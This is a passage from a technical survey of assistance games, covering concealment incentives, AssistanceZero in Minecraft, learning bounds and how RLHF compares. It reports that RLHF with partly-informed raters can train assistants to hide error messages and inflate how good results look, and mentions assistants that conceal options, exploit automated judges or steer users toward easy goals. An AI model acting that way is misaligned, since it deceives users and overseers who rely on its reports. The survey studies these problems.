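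If she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, her chance of choosing correctly depends on how large she thinks the difference is:

| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of the right choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The manual is worth 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary. The manual makes her a little more careful when the stakes are high, but much less careful when they are low.

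Emmons and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every positive β. When β is 0.5, the manual is better, at 3.71 against 3.52. In general, a sufficiently unreliable human does at least as well with more information, while a sufficiently reliable one does better without details that only tell her how much better the best option is. For a very reliable human, the benefit of hiding those details is negligible because she hardly ever errs.

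They introduce the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation does not include length or difficulty. The result comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Whether an assistant should summarise for a real person depends on how that person actually makes mistakes. They do not prove that any communication channel removes this incentive.

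### How much to hide

Hiding options can also keep the human from using information that only she has. To measure this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide up to four products, and the human then chooses from the rest using the numbers she sees. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest numbers on its side, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

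The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a human who always picks the highest number she sees:

| Products hidden | Average value if the assistant sees none of its numbers | Average value if it sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If an assistant knows nothing, hiding products can only do harm. An assistant that sees all its numbers should hide two or three products, which removes the worst ones by its numbers but leaves the human some choice. If it hides four, it makes the decision for her without using what she knows. If the two could share all their numbers, they would average 1.48, so even well-judged hiding works much less well than sharing information directly.

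The researchers ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting, with a Boltzmann-rational human. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, even though it could see only two of the five numbers. As she became more reliable, the assistant did better by hiding fewer. For a human of fixed reliability, the assistant gained more by hiding products when it could see more. No people took part, and the assistant couldn't explain its choices, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often a real assistant would be in this position.

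### Feedback from people who see only part of the result

In the CUDA example, the optimal assistant turned logging on and revealed its failures. Lang, Foote and colleagues had already shown in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding failures. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that the people who compare outputs can see everything the system did.

Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only part of the situation. She forms a belief about what happened and compares results by their expected value under that belief. The training program doesn't account for her partial view, so it learns how good each result looks to her. With enough data, it selects the policy whose results look best to her.

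In their example, an assistant installing software can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 to her and an untouched system 0. If she sees an error, she knows that the installation failed. If she sees no error, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she values that outcome at −0.1. When she compares two failed installations, one with the error visible and one with it hidden, she prefers the hidden one 71% of the time with β at 1. Training then teaches the assistant to hide errors. If she assumed that silence always meant a hidden failure, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding them.

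A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when it makes people overestimate its results more than they would with the best policy. It shows *overjustification* when it accepts worse results in order to look good, for example by cluttering its output with long logs to show that it did the work. If a given state always produces the same observation, any policy that RLHF selects provably either is truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

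This setting differs from the assistance game partly in what the human knows. If she knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, her feedback would be right on average, and a policy that looked good to her would be good. But people who rate a system's outputs don't know its policy, which also changes during training. Lang and colleagues suggest including the person's beliefs in the training program's model of her. This can sometimes recover what she wants, and it improved performance in their small experiments. In other cases, no amount of her feedback contains enough information. The designer would also have to make another assumption about the human, specifying what she believes when she sees a given result.

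Some practical evidence for the problem came before the theory. In 2017, people giving feedback on a simulated robot hand misinterpreted its movements. Emmons and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues and by Marcus Williams and colleagues, in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. These experiments support the concern about RLHF, but they don't test the incentives in assistance games, where the assistant already has the right objective.

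### Whether a well-meaning assistant would always be open

An assistant can share a person's goals completely and still do best by showing her less, or even by showing her something false. The list of CUDA versions and the altered display are examples.

One could reply that these examples leave out how people feel about having information hidden from them. If the user dislikes having versions removed from her list, her true reward function includes that dislike, and the assistant should take it into account. With four versions available and one compatible, removing the others raises her chance of success from 25% to 100%. The assistant would then show her the full list only if her dislike of concealment outweighed 0.75 of the value of a working installation. It would treat openness as one of her preferences, which it could still trade off against the others.

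The two papers also judge policies by a payoff that may not capture everything the human wants. Garber and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise this payoff may be acting against her wider preferences. The same is true of an assistant that conceals information to maximise it. A user who notices missing information can't easily tell whether the assistant removed it to help her, because training rewarded it for looking good, or because its objective is wrong.

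Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make systems disclose when they interfere and let users override it. An assistant that shortened the list could say how many versions it had removed and why, and offer to show them all. This would keep nearly all the benefit of the shorter list, and the user wouldn't have to infer the assistant's policy from what was missing.

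## Solving larger assistance games, 2025 and 2026

The examples in the previous section have only a few cases each, so a researcher can find the best policies by hand. For years, experiments on assistance games were not much bigger. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, on small two-dimensional grids where the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones. They built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals and trained an assistant for it that real people found useful.

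### Why there were so few goals

Solving an assistance game exactly requires tracking a probability for every goal and planning for every belief the assistant might come to hold. The faster 2018 method removed one exponential term from this calculation, but it still computes a separate value for each goal under each plan.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, proved that the problem is hard even in a simple form. In their hidden-goal MDP, the human follows a fixed rule and only her goal is hidden. The assistant is in one of several MDPs, one for each goal, and doesn't know which. Finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a deterministic result. Solving a general POMDP with deterministic results is only NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. The hidden-goal problem remains PSPACE-complete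 because the human may still choose her actions at random.

The proof relies on a human whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, the kind of case Fern and colleagues call pathological. They also studied a restricted model in which the human is competent, accepts help when it is useful, and loses nothing when it isn't. In this model, a short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. If all goals are equally likely, the limit on its loss grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from ten goals to a hundred only doubles it. A large number of goals is therefore less of an obstacle when people's actions reveal what they want.

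### The assistance POMDP

Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the human's policy is held fixed, finding the assistant's best response is an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state combines the world state s, which the assistant sees, with θ, which it doesn't. The human's action becomes one more source of chance:

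$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

Here the human's policy is known in advance, so the assistant can update its belief by Bayes' rule, as in the first kitchen examples. In the full game, the meaning of a human action depends on a policy that the solver still has to find.

This is essentially the hidden-goal MDP again, so it loses some of what the 2016 game added. The solution is a best response to one model of the human, and the modeled human doesn't adjust her actions to what the assistant already believes. If real people behave differently from the model, the assistant may serve them badly.

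### A house that only the human can see

The test game takes place in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together. The human sees a transparent plan of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions.

The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of 1,100 places, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. The reward parameter θ is the finished house. Ten kinds of block can fill just 400 places in 10<sup>400</sup> ways. The houses come from a collection that people designed freely, and the researchers kept some back for testing. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions in total, though only a few are possible at any given moment.

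Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance, the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current blocks into the finished house. The reward is the progress made in one step:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Undoing and redoing work, as the vacuum robot did when it dumped its dirt and cleaned it up again, would gain nothing here, because breaking a correct block loses the point earned by placing it.

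Some help requires little knowledge of the plan. Most houses need a foundation, for example, so the assistant can start digging once the human has marked the outline. It has to know much more about the particular house before it can add the final decorations.

### An assistant that learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy over many games towards actions that lead to more reward. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. After training, the assistant built 0% of the house, and its partner needed as many actions as when building alone.

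They blame the reward signal. The human and the assistant share the reward, so it depends on the human's blocks as well as the assistant's. Even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong, and early in training nearly every guess is. If a block has a probability p of being correct, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average. An assistant that is right one time in five loses an average of 0.6 per block, so it does better by placing none. In the early games, the assistant mainly learns to stop building, and it then gets little evidence about when building would increase the reward.

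Two changes helped slightly. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, it built 3.5% of the house. With an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block, it reached 7.2%. Under the first change, the assistant is no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

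### The four outputs of AssistanceZero

PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from one noisy number. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by tree search, which means simulating different sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. A chess program can do this because it knows the rules. An assistant does not know what the human will do next or how much reward a block will earn, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. Given everything that has happened so far, the network produces four outputs:

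- **Policy:** a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- **Value:** the total reward it expects from this point on.
- **Goal:** for each place in the grid, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each action the human might take next.

The goal output needs only 11,000 numbers, ten for each place, instead of a probability for each of 10<sup>400</sup> houses. But it treats each place separately, so if the house is either all stone or all wood, it can only give each place an even chance of either material. The network has a memory, though, so once the human places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone everywhere.

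### How the search uses the predictions

Each simulation starts from the current position. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has rarely tried but the policy output rates highly. It then draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out where the blocks would be. It repeats this until it reaches a position it has not visited before, where the network estimates the value of the rest of the game. The search uses that estimate to update the value of every action along the way. The program runs 100 simulations for each decision in training, and the actions the search tried most often become the most likely choices.

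The reward at each simulated step is an average over the predicted goals:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here h′ is the history including the simulated actions. If the network gives a place an 80% chance of being stone, putting stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting is better. The simulated human actions also change the later predictions, so the search can account for what the assistant might learn by waiting.

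In practice, the program uses a less noisy version of this formula. It judges the human's block by the goal prediction after her action and the assistant's block by the prediction before her action. The human has seen the plan, so her putting a block somewhere is evidence that it belongs there. The assistant's own choice is not evidence, because the assistant has not seen the plan.

### What the network learns from

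Training alternates between playing games with the search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- The policy term is the difference between the policy output and the choices the search arrived at, so the network gradually learns to choose well without searching.
- The value term is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the reward that the pair went on to earn.
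- The goal term is large when the network gave the true house a low probability. The training program knows the true house, although the assistant never sees it while playing.
- A stabilising term penalises goal predictions that have moved far from those the network made when it played the game. Without it, the network tends to fit the last few houses it saw too closely.
- The human-action term is large when the network gave a low probability to what the human actually did.

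In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with all five terms and 18.1% without the stabilising term. Without memory, it contributed nothing because it could not accumulate evidence about the goal.

The main comparison used 1,000 games with houses that did not appear in training:

| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human's placements and breakages | Built by the assistant |
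|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did 21% less work and the pair finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and it used only the network's policy output. The search was therefore useful mainly for training the network.

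### Making a model of the human

These results are for a simulated human, and an assistant trained with a poor simulation may not help real people. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight human models of three kinds.

Two of the models were reward-based, trained by reinforcement learning to build houses alone. One of these approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were imitation models, trained on recorded games from a set of 18 in which one of five people built a house. The person built alone in half of the games and was helped in the other half by an experienced Minecraft player who did not see the plan. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

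The other three combined the two approaches using a method called piKL. Each starts with an imitation model's probabilities, then uses tree search to shift them towards actions that earn more reward. A setting controls how far they shift, and the researchers chose a value at which the model predicted people's actions well and built at about their speed.

The table compares four of the models with people. The prediction error measures how low a probability the model assigned to the actions that people took when building alone.

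| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search, all 18 games | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people's actions poorly. The imitation model is the best at predicting single actions, but it builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate over a long game. The combined model predicts almost as well as the imitation model and builds at about the same speed as people.

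The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The combined models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-based models the worst. This is practical evidence for a concern raised in the work on what behaviour reveals, that inference can go wrong when Boltzmann rationality describes the person poorly. The evidence comes from one game, though, and a reward-based model that builds at superhuman speed gives an assistant little practice in helping someone slower.

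### A study with sixteen people

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one trained more like today's commercial systems. They had the imitation model play 10,000 games, removed the plan from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This step corresponds to pretraining a language model on human text. They then fine-tuned the network to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. They tested 540 combinations of settings and chose the best.

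When paired with the combined human model, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the human's actions only from 245 to 241. The assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced the human's actions to 179.

Sixteen people took part in the study. Each built one house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert who could not see the plan. The order of the conditions varied between participants, so that practice would not favour any of them. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

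| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response; the network had learned to treat a broken block as evidence about the plan for the rest of the wall.

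The study did not include an assistant trained by RLHF, the method most companies use, so it cannot show that assistance games work better. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that in RLHF, people usually compare single responses. More than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They outline a way to train language models in an assistance game, but have not tried it.

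The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is also uneven. That assistant learned from nine games with an expert, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million simulated steps with a program that had been given the right answer. Some of AssistanceZero's lead may come from this training rather than from the assistance game itself. A designer could train another assistant this way only where a program can simulate the user and check the result.

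The game also leaves out several difficulties described in earlier sections. The human has a complete plan in front of her, so she always knows what she wants, and the reward measures it exactly. The test houses are new but come from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suits them. The experiment shows that the number of goals is no longer the main obstacle when the goals have a regular structure. It doesn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, or what the assistant would do if its reward were wrong.

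### When both players have to learn

Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the human's policy. The 2026 algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both players learn, but in a much simpler repeated game. In each round, the human acts on her current preference θ, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The players carry only what they have learned into the next round.

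Even this game has a very large number of possible policies. The human's policy assigns one of her M<sub>H</sub> actions to each of N preferences, and the assistant's assigns one of its M<sub>A</sub> actions to each of hers. With ten preferences and five actions each, the number of policy pairs is

$$M_H^{\,N} \times M_A^{\,M_H} = 5^{10} \times 5^{5} \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$$

A computer needs to check only the assistant's 3,125 policies, because for each one it can easily find the human's best reply, one preference at a time. But if the human and the assistant have twenty actions each, the assistant has about 10<sup>26</sup> policies.

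The measure of success is *assistance regret*. It compares what the players earned over T rounds with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_A^{t}; \theta_t)$$

The 63% guarantee corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is 900α, or about 569, and players who earned 500 have a regret of about 69.

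### Where the 63% comes from

Suppose the human has five buttons, and the assistant responds to each by bringing one of many trays of drinks. The buttons are only signals, so the players should choose the five trays that together are most likely to include the drink she wants. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a fast learning algorithm with a better guarantee than this would also beat the limit for maximum coverage, which is impossible unless RP equals NP. It is widely conjectured that they differ.

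To reach 63%, the paper's algorithm first gives each button a weighted mixture of trays, and counts a drink as fully available if the weights of the trays that hold it add up to at least 1 across the buttons. This version of the problem is easy to optimise. The algorithm then draws one tray for each button according to the weights. In a bad case, the trays that hold a drink have a total weight of one fifth on each of five buttons. If the draws are independent, the chance that all five miss the drink is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, so she can get it 67% of the time. With more buttons, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

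This limit applies to the worst case among large games. Players may be able to do much better in a small game or one with a helpful structure.

### What the human must do

To reach the target, the human has to run the planning algorithm herself. Each round, she uses all her past preferences to compute a policy for both players, then follows her part of it. She has to know the reward for every combination of preference and actions. She also has to change policy rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn what each of her actions means.

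The assistant's job is easier because it can run a separate standard learner for each human action. Each learner needs only the available responses and the rewards that followed them, but it has to adapt quickly when the human changes policy. The regret is at most the regret of the human's plan plus the loss from the assistant's delay in adapting.

If the players agree on a code before the game, the bound on regret grows roughly as T<sup>1/2</sup>, the best possible rate, instead of T<sup>3/4</sup>. When the human changes policy, she plays a secret sequence of actions to announce the change, then uses further actions to tell the assistant its new policy. With five actions each and a million rounds, the announcement takes 18 rounds and the policy another five. During those rounds, she ignores what she currently wants.

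The bounds also depend on the number of actions. Suppose each player has five actions, the unstated constants are 1, and the best pair would earn 1 in every round. The T<sup>3/4</sup> bound then allows the players to earn nothing for about 2.7 million rounds. With the shared code, they could earn nothing for about 6,300 rounds. Logarithmic factors, omitted here, would raise both figures considerably. The theorems therefore describe what the players can eventually achieve but give little information about a person's first weeks with an assistant.

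Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that learning can fail if the human's preferences change in response to how the players act. Suppose there are ten preferences and nine signals, and the assistant earns 1 if it guesses the preference. The best fixed pair would earn at least 0.9 a round. An adversary that picks each preference after studying the players' past behaviour can hold them to an average of 0.5 forever, which is less than 63% of 0.9 (0.57).

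Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ran no experiments. They leave open whether players can reach the faster rate without a code, and how to extend the results to an assistant with private information. Long interactions in which the preference stays the same, such as a game that two players spend building one house, are also an open problem.

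## Assistance games and the training of language models, 2020 onwards

Companies train chatbots mainly by RLHF, not by solving assistance games. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for assistance games over the more common approach, which they called reward learning. In reward learning, one part of a system works out what the person wants and a second part acts on the result. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, and it learns about the reward parameter θ only because knowing more helps it earn more reward.

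### Baking a pie for Alice

Shah illustrated the difference in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

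A reward-learning robot can't form this plan, because one part of it asks the questions and a separate part does the baking. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the rest takes another hour, and Alice gets home at six. If the robot guesses, a pie is ready at six, but there is only a one in three chance that it's the right one. If the robot finishes learning before it starts baking, the right pie is ready at eight. The assistive robot has the right pie ready at seven, because it can make a plain crust that works for all three pies before it knows which one Alice wants.

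The assistive robot also has a reason to ask only about things that affect its plans. A reward-learning system can choose its own questions too, but it chooses the ones that should tell it most about θ. In an assistance game, a question is worth the improvement it is expected to make to the assistant's later choice of action a:

$$V = E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a E[R(a;\theta) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a E[R(a;\theta)]$$

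If the right pie gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, asking about the filling raises the expected reward from 1/3 to 1, so the question is worth 2/3. If the kitchen contains only apples, the question is worth nothing, because Alice would get an apple pie whatever she said, even though her answer would reveal just as much about her tastes.

Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to a two-phase assistance game in which the assistant can only communicate in the first phase and only act in the second. An assistant that can mix communication and action can do everything the two-phase assistant can, so its best policy is at least as good. However, that policy is harder to find, and the assistant has to predict the human's behavior correctly. For example, if a robot makes a pie crust expecting Alice to come home and choose the filling, but she is working late, the crust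 may be wasted.

### RLHF and the assistance game compared

RLHF resembles reward learning because it learns a reward and then optimises it. But Shah points out that human feedback could train a model either to ask questions and wait for answers or to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF as usually practised favours guessing, because raters compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a pie recipe want apple and 40% want cherry. Raters give the right recipe 1, the wrong recipe 0 and a clarifying question 0.3, because it hasn't yet produced a recipe. The apple recipe averages 0.6, so training teaches the model to give it without asking. If the raters judged the whole conversation, the question would score slightly less than 1, because answering it is a small bother for the user.

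Raters who considered how the conversation would continue would reward a clarifying question, so the fault is in what they are asked to compare, not in human feedback itself. Some researchers have changed the comparison. Lior Shani and colleagues extended preference-based training to multi-turn conversations in 2024, and *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025) evaluates a response by where the conversation is likely to go next.

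| | RLHF as usually practised | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What training maximises | A reward estimated from people's judgments, usually of one response at a time | The human's own reward over the whole interaction |
| Uncertainty about the human | The reward model gives a single estimate, and training doesn't reward the assistant for staying unsure | The assistant's belief about θ affects every choice it makes |
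| The human's role | A rater, who judges from outside | A partner, who acts, answers and corrects |
| When a clarifying question pays | When raters prefer the message that contains it | When the answer should lead to a better result |
| What the designer has to supply | Prompts and judgments | A model of the human, a range of possible goals and a way to score the result |

The last row contains the main argument for RLHF. RLHF needs no simulated human, because real people provide the judgments. The designer doesn't have to predict how a user will answer a question or list what users might want. RLHF still relies on a model of how raters choose, but this assumes much less than a model of everything a person might say in a conversation. RLHF also works with the largest models, which nobody has shown for assistance games.

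It is also often easier to judge behaviour than to specify it. Shah gives the example of training a program to find a waterfall in Minecraft. He would not know how to write code that recognises a waterfall from a grid of pixels, but a network can learn to do it from examples that people have labelled. A person giving feedback only has to say what the system should do in particular situations, whereas a handwritten reward function determines the best behaviour in every situation that could arise.

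A model trained by RLHF may also infer much about its user. Laidlaw and colleagues note that pretraining on human text gives a model some grasp of how people's goals are structured. But training constrains only the model's behaviour on the training examples, which many different internal procedures could produce. Some would keep track of what the user might want, and others would follow a rule such as asking a question whenever a request is short. The same is true of a network trained in an assistance game, so such training does not guarantee that the model will reason as the theory describes.

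### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to train a language model in an assistance game. The actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far. The human and the assistant take turns until the human ends the conversation. θ is a written task description drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. One language model plays the human and sees the description. At the end, another model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

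For example, the description might ask for a wedding speech that lasts under three minutes and doesn't mention the bride's first husband. The simulated human begins by asking for help with a wedding speech. An assistant that immediately writes five pages will probably fail, while one that asks about length and topics to avoid has a better chance. Training doesn't have to reward the questions directly, because asking them improves the final score.

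The judge is also meant to reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive. An assistant that convinced the simulated human that a ten-minute speech lasted three minutes would still score badly, because the judge compares the speech with the description. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the human. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the human would never notice.

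In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), the user has requirements that the assistant can't see, and a user model generates replies from those requirements and the conversation so far. The assistant is scored on the completed task, with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. The hidden requirements correspond to θ and the user model to a fixed human policy, so the setup is essentially the assistance POMDP of the previous section.

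The penalty keeps the assistant from asking about everything, but the designer has to choose its size, and the right size differs between people. Someone writing a wedding speech may enjoy ten questions about it, while someone trying to fix a website that has just gone down may not want any.

Other papers from autumn 2026 train models to find out what users want. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) deals with open-ended conversation, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deals with cases where the model can ask only a limited number of questions. So researchers who have never used the term "assistance game" may arrive at much the same training problem.

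### Simulated users and automated judges

The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal in Minecraft, where the researchers could check their simulations against recordings of people with a known plan. Simulated chat users are harder to check this way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest adjusting them with records of real chats, but those records contain only what people typed, which leaves out some of what they wanted.

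A language model that plays a user may be more patient and articulate than a real user. If the simulated user answers every question fully, the assistant will learn that questions take users little effort and are always useful. If the simulated user puts its whole task into the first message, the assistant will never learn to ask. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how useful such simulations are for building assistants.

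Simulated users can be artificial. In the test from *Clarification Is Not Enough* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user and also marks the final answers. The simulated user has a reference clarifying question and the reply to it. If the tested model asks a question with the same meaning, the simulated user gives that reply. Otherwise it returns only the word "irrelevant". This makes the test easy to score, but a real person would usually answer a sensible question that the designers hadn't thought of. A model trained with this user would learn to guess the reference question.

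The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is using the reply to a clarifying question to answer correctly. A benchmark would detect this problem if it scored the end of the conversation, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, instead of only counting good questions.

But an assistant trained to satisfy an automated judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that their scheme would reduce the incentive for deception, and they assume that the judge is as capable as the assistant. Even a perfect judge can check a response only against the written description. If the description doesn't mention that the bride's grandmother will be in the audience, a speech full of obscene jokes could get full marks. The description is a proxy for what the user wants, like the reward function written by the engineer who forgot about lava.

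### Goals written in plain language

In Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, the task stays the same throughout the conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let it change in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Someone who asks an assistant to buy cake ingredients may decide during the conversation that she wants a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that one guest can't eat dairy. Nobody could have listed all her possible goals in advance, and she formed some of them only after the conversation began.

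Ma and colleagues' *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Each goal is a sentence in plain language, and the reward is the number of current goals that are satisfied. A planner that solved this game exactly might try to persuade the user to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues described this problem for preferences that an assistant can influence. But solving the game exactly is infeasible, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method is optimal.

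That method, GOOD (for "Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"), uses existing language models without training them further. After each exchange, one model proposes sets of goals that would fit the conversation, including goals the user has only implied. GOOD then drops unlikely sets and ranks the rest. The simpler version asks a model to pick the most likely set. The other version holds a tournament in which a model repeatedly judges which of two sets is more likely, and each set gets a score:

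$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where α counts the points for wins and β the points for losses. A decisive comparison is worth two points, so a set that wins four comparisons and loses one has an α of 8, a β of 2 and a score of 0.8. GOOD treats these points as evidence about a true win rate and also calculates how uncertain that rate is. Sets with a high score and low uncertainty guide the next action. The assistant can ask more about the others.

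This is easier to inspect than a list of reward weights, because a user could read the goals and correct them. But the score is not the probability that a set of goals is right. If three sets have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the model judges every comparison correctly, the first set wins them all and scores 1. Extra comparisons can also reduce the variance, which measures uncertainty, even if they use the same conversation and the user has said nothing new. The variance is about 0.015 with 8 points for and 2 against, but about 0.002 with 80 and 20. A low variance may therefore show only that the model is consistent.

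Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the 20 candidate goals included rephrasings of the right answer, the tournament always chose one of them. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal, or for a probability distribution, was right 56% to 63% of the time. When GOOD had to generate its own candidates, the tournament was right 33% of the time, slightly less often than a model that answered the question directly (37%). Ranking can't find the right goal if it isn't among the candidates, just as Bayesian inference can't find a reward that has zero probability under the prior.

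The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. They compared GOOD with an assistant that used the whole conversation and one that used only a summary. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both on the finished task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and for programming, where fewer results could satisfy the user, than for shopping, where many baskets were acceptable.

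"At least one version" is a generous standard, because a method with several versions has several chances to win. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the scoring penalised systems that displayed no goals, and neither rival displayed any. The users were language models given written profiles, and a language model awarded the scores. In a small check, human evaluators' scores for finished baskets and robot actions correlated closely with the automated ones (0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot). This supports the automated judge on those tasks, but GOOD did not assist any real users.

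### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant might avoid these difficulties if it could help without knowing the goal. One way is to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens next. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it as the largest amount of information that a sequence of n actions can carry about the state that follows:

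$$C = \max_{p(a^n \mid s_t)} I(a^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

If a woman can reliably reach any of four rooms, her empowerment is two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to say which room she chose. If three of the rooms are locked, her empowerment is zero. An assistant that unlocks them has probably helped her, whichever room she wants.

Yuqing Du and colleagues tested helping through empowerment with simulated and real users in *AvE* (2020). They found that inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, empowerment could significantly increase people's success rate, but people took longer to reach their goals.

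*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often guess what the programmer intends and write a long block that she has to fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where she has a real choice to make.

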